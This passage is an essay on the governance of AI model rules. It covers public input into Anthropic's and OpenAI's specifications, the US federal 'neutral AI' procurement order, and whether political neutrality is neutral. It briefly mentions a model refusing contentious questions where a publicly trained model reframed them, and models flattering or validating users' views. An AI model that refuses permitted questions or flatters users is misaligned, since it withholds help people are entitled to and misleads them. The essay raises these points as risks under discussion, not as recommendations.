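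The companies differ in how much they say about who approves the rules. OpenAI says any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Askell is the primary author of Anthropic's constitution, and Carlsmith wrote substantial parts of it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, objects that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of changing the constitution or who must approve changes.

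### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants voted on short statements about how it should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. In Coyne's terms, the participants had some authority over the principles, and an AI system then applied them to particular answers.

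Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, who ran the experiment, compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively when the other model might refuse. Anthropic later took a principle about respecting disability rights from this work and added it to the rules for Claude 3. The experiment showed that public input can change a model's behaviour, but it didn't give the public a lasting role in approving Anthropic's rules.

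OpenAI ran its largest published exercise in 2025, after pilot studies mentioned in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged answers to prompts where the ideal behaviour was open to dispute. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining the ranking. Three of the answers were written to reflect different realistic opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. This gave people a wider choice of values than four answers sampled in the usual way.

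Each ranking yields six pairs, so the exercise produced between 30,000 and 120,000 comparisons, about as many as the preference datasets of 2022 contained. OpenAI used them to look for changes to make to its written rules.

1. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the existing Spec.
2. The researchers looked for prompts on which people and the model disagreed.
3. A researcher, or in another version of the process a reasoning model, proposed changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement.
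4. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected each proposal.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had previously trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the average is a poor measure of how well the Spec matched public opinion on contested topics.

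LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on generating political content in response to the exercise, but declined participants' wish for political content tailored to particular audiences. In its own account, OpenAI mentions large-scale targeted persuasion as a risk that people can't see when they judge one answer at a time. This objection is reasonable, but OpenAI's power to decline shows that the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the decision.

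OpenAI acknowledges this and other limits. It chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It names legitimacy as an unresolved concern, partly because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. In March 2026 it still said it was investing in collective alignment, but its staff kept the power to approve changes.

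### The US government as a customer

Governments can also influence what models say by setting conditions on the ones they buy. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models purchased by federal agencies to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should apply these principles to their purchases.

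The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. A published rulebook can therefore help a company win government contracts as well as inform the public. The order doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT or Claude. But building a separate model for the government costs money, so a company may prefer to adjust the one it sells to everybody.

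The order's wording also shows how hard it is to define neutrality without taking a side. Its example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Some Americans would agree with that description, while others regard DEI policies as ordinary fairness. An official who applied the order to a model's answer about hiring would have to take a position in that dispute.

Critics have seen such pressure in company rules too. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that Claude's neutral answers can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and argues that Anthropic is bringing Claude into line with current US political demands. Anthropic says it began training Claude to be even-handed more than a year before the order, which is partial evidence against this claim but doesn't show when it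 added the line about traditional values.

### Is neutrality neutral?

Both companies have made neutrality the default. The usual argument for it is that people with opposing politics use the same model and should all be able to trust it. A doctor or librarian who kept volunteering views on abortion would lose the trust of many of the people they serve, and a chatbot talks to far more people than either does. OpenAI adds that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

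The main objection to neutrality is that it requires value judgments. Anthropic wants Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but somebody has to decide where consensus exists. Many people would want a balanced account of abortion, and few would want one of whether slavery was wrong, but a person who considers abortion a grave injustice may see no reason to treat the two differently. A balanced answer also requires choosing which positions to include and which terms to use. "Fetus" and "unborn child" refer to the same being, and each term sounds partisan to some readers.

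*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news analysis from October 2025, similarly objects that OpenAI tests for political bias without ever defining bias, and has instead chosen several behaviours to discourage. These choices may be sensible, but a model can do well on such a test and still define the two sides in a way that one of them rejects.

Presenting both sides can also mislead when the dispute is partly factual. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a review of the 2024 version, made this point, calling "both sides" neutrality crude and recommending a clearer separation of facts from values. For example, whether abortion raises the risk of a particular disease is an empirical question, unlike whether a fetus has a right to life, and a model should report the evidence on it even if that weakens one side's case. Anthropic's rules partly address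 the problem by requiring accuracy as well as balance on politically sensitive topics.

Neutrality can be a value choice and still be better than partisanship. People who disagree about abortion might agree that a model used by hundreds of millions of people shouldn't campaign on it. Stray and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since two-sided answers received nearly equal approval. Opponents of legal abortion were the exception, and some of them may feel that treating the question as open already concedes too much.

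### Representation, personalisation and company judgment

A default chosen by a representative group would have a better claim to legitimacy than one chosen by a company. Coyne considers this most important where the decision has a large effect on the public. But comparing answers is a poor way to legislate. OpenAI found that its participants judged each behaviour without weighing it against other principles, and suggested giving people more context and more time to deliberate. A panel that heard arguments before voting would be closer to Coyne's mini-legislature than a crowd clicking on answers, though each judgment would cost more.

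Another difficulty is responsibility. If a public panel approves a rule and the model then gives harmful advice, the company can blame the panel, even though its members don't control how the rule is put into practice. Coyne recognises this as an argument for extension, which leaves responsibility with the developer.

Personalisation would avoid the need for a single answer. OpenAI writes that no one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different perspectives and value systems. A Catholic user and a secular one could each get answers about abortion that start from their own premises. The risk is that people hear only what they already believe, and that models flatter users rather than respect their values. OpenAI reduces that risk by requiring an explicit instruction, so users at least know that they have asked for a slant.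 Somebody still has to decide how far personalisation may go. When OpenAI's participants wanted more tailored political content than the company thought safe, the company set the limit.

Companies also have a case for deciding. They can consider effects across millions of conversations that no annotator sees, and they are responsible for the product. Coyne adds that a company has something like a property right in how its model speaks. He gives this right the most weight on matters of style, where nobody else has much claim to be consulted, and less in political controversies. Expert judgment has a similar limit. A doctor knows more than most people about the risks of an abortion, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether abortion should be legal.

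Users can't vote a company's managers out, and switching to another model helps only if its rules are different. Publishing the rules gives outsiders some influence, because they can compare a model's answers with the company's stated intentions. OpenAI released a set of tests for this purpose alongside its March 2026 explanation. If ChatGPT lectured a user about abortion, the user could show that the answer broke OpenAI's own rules. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are wrong can criticise them in public, but OpenAI's staff still decide whether to change them.
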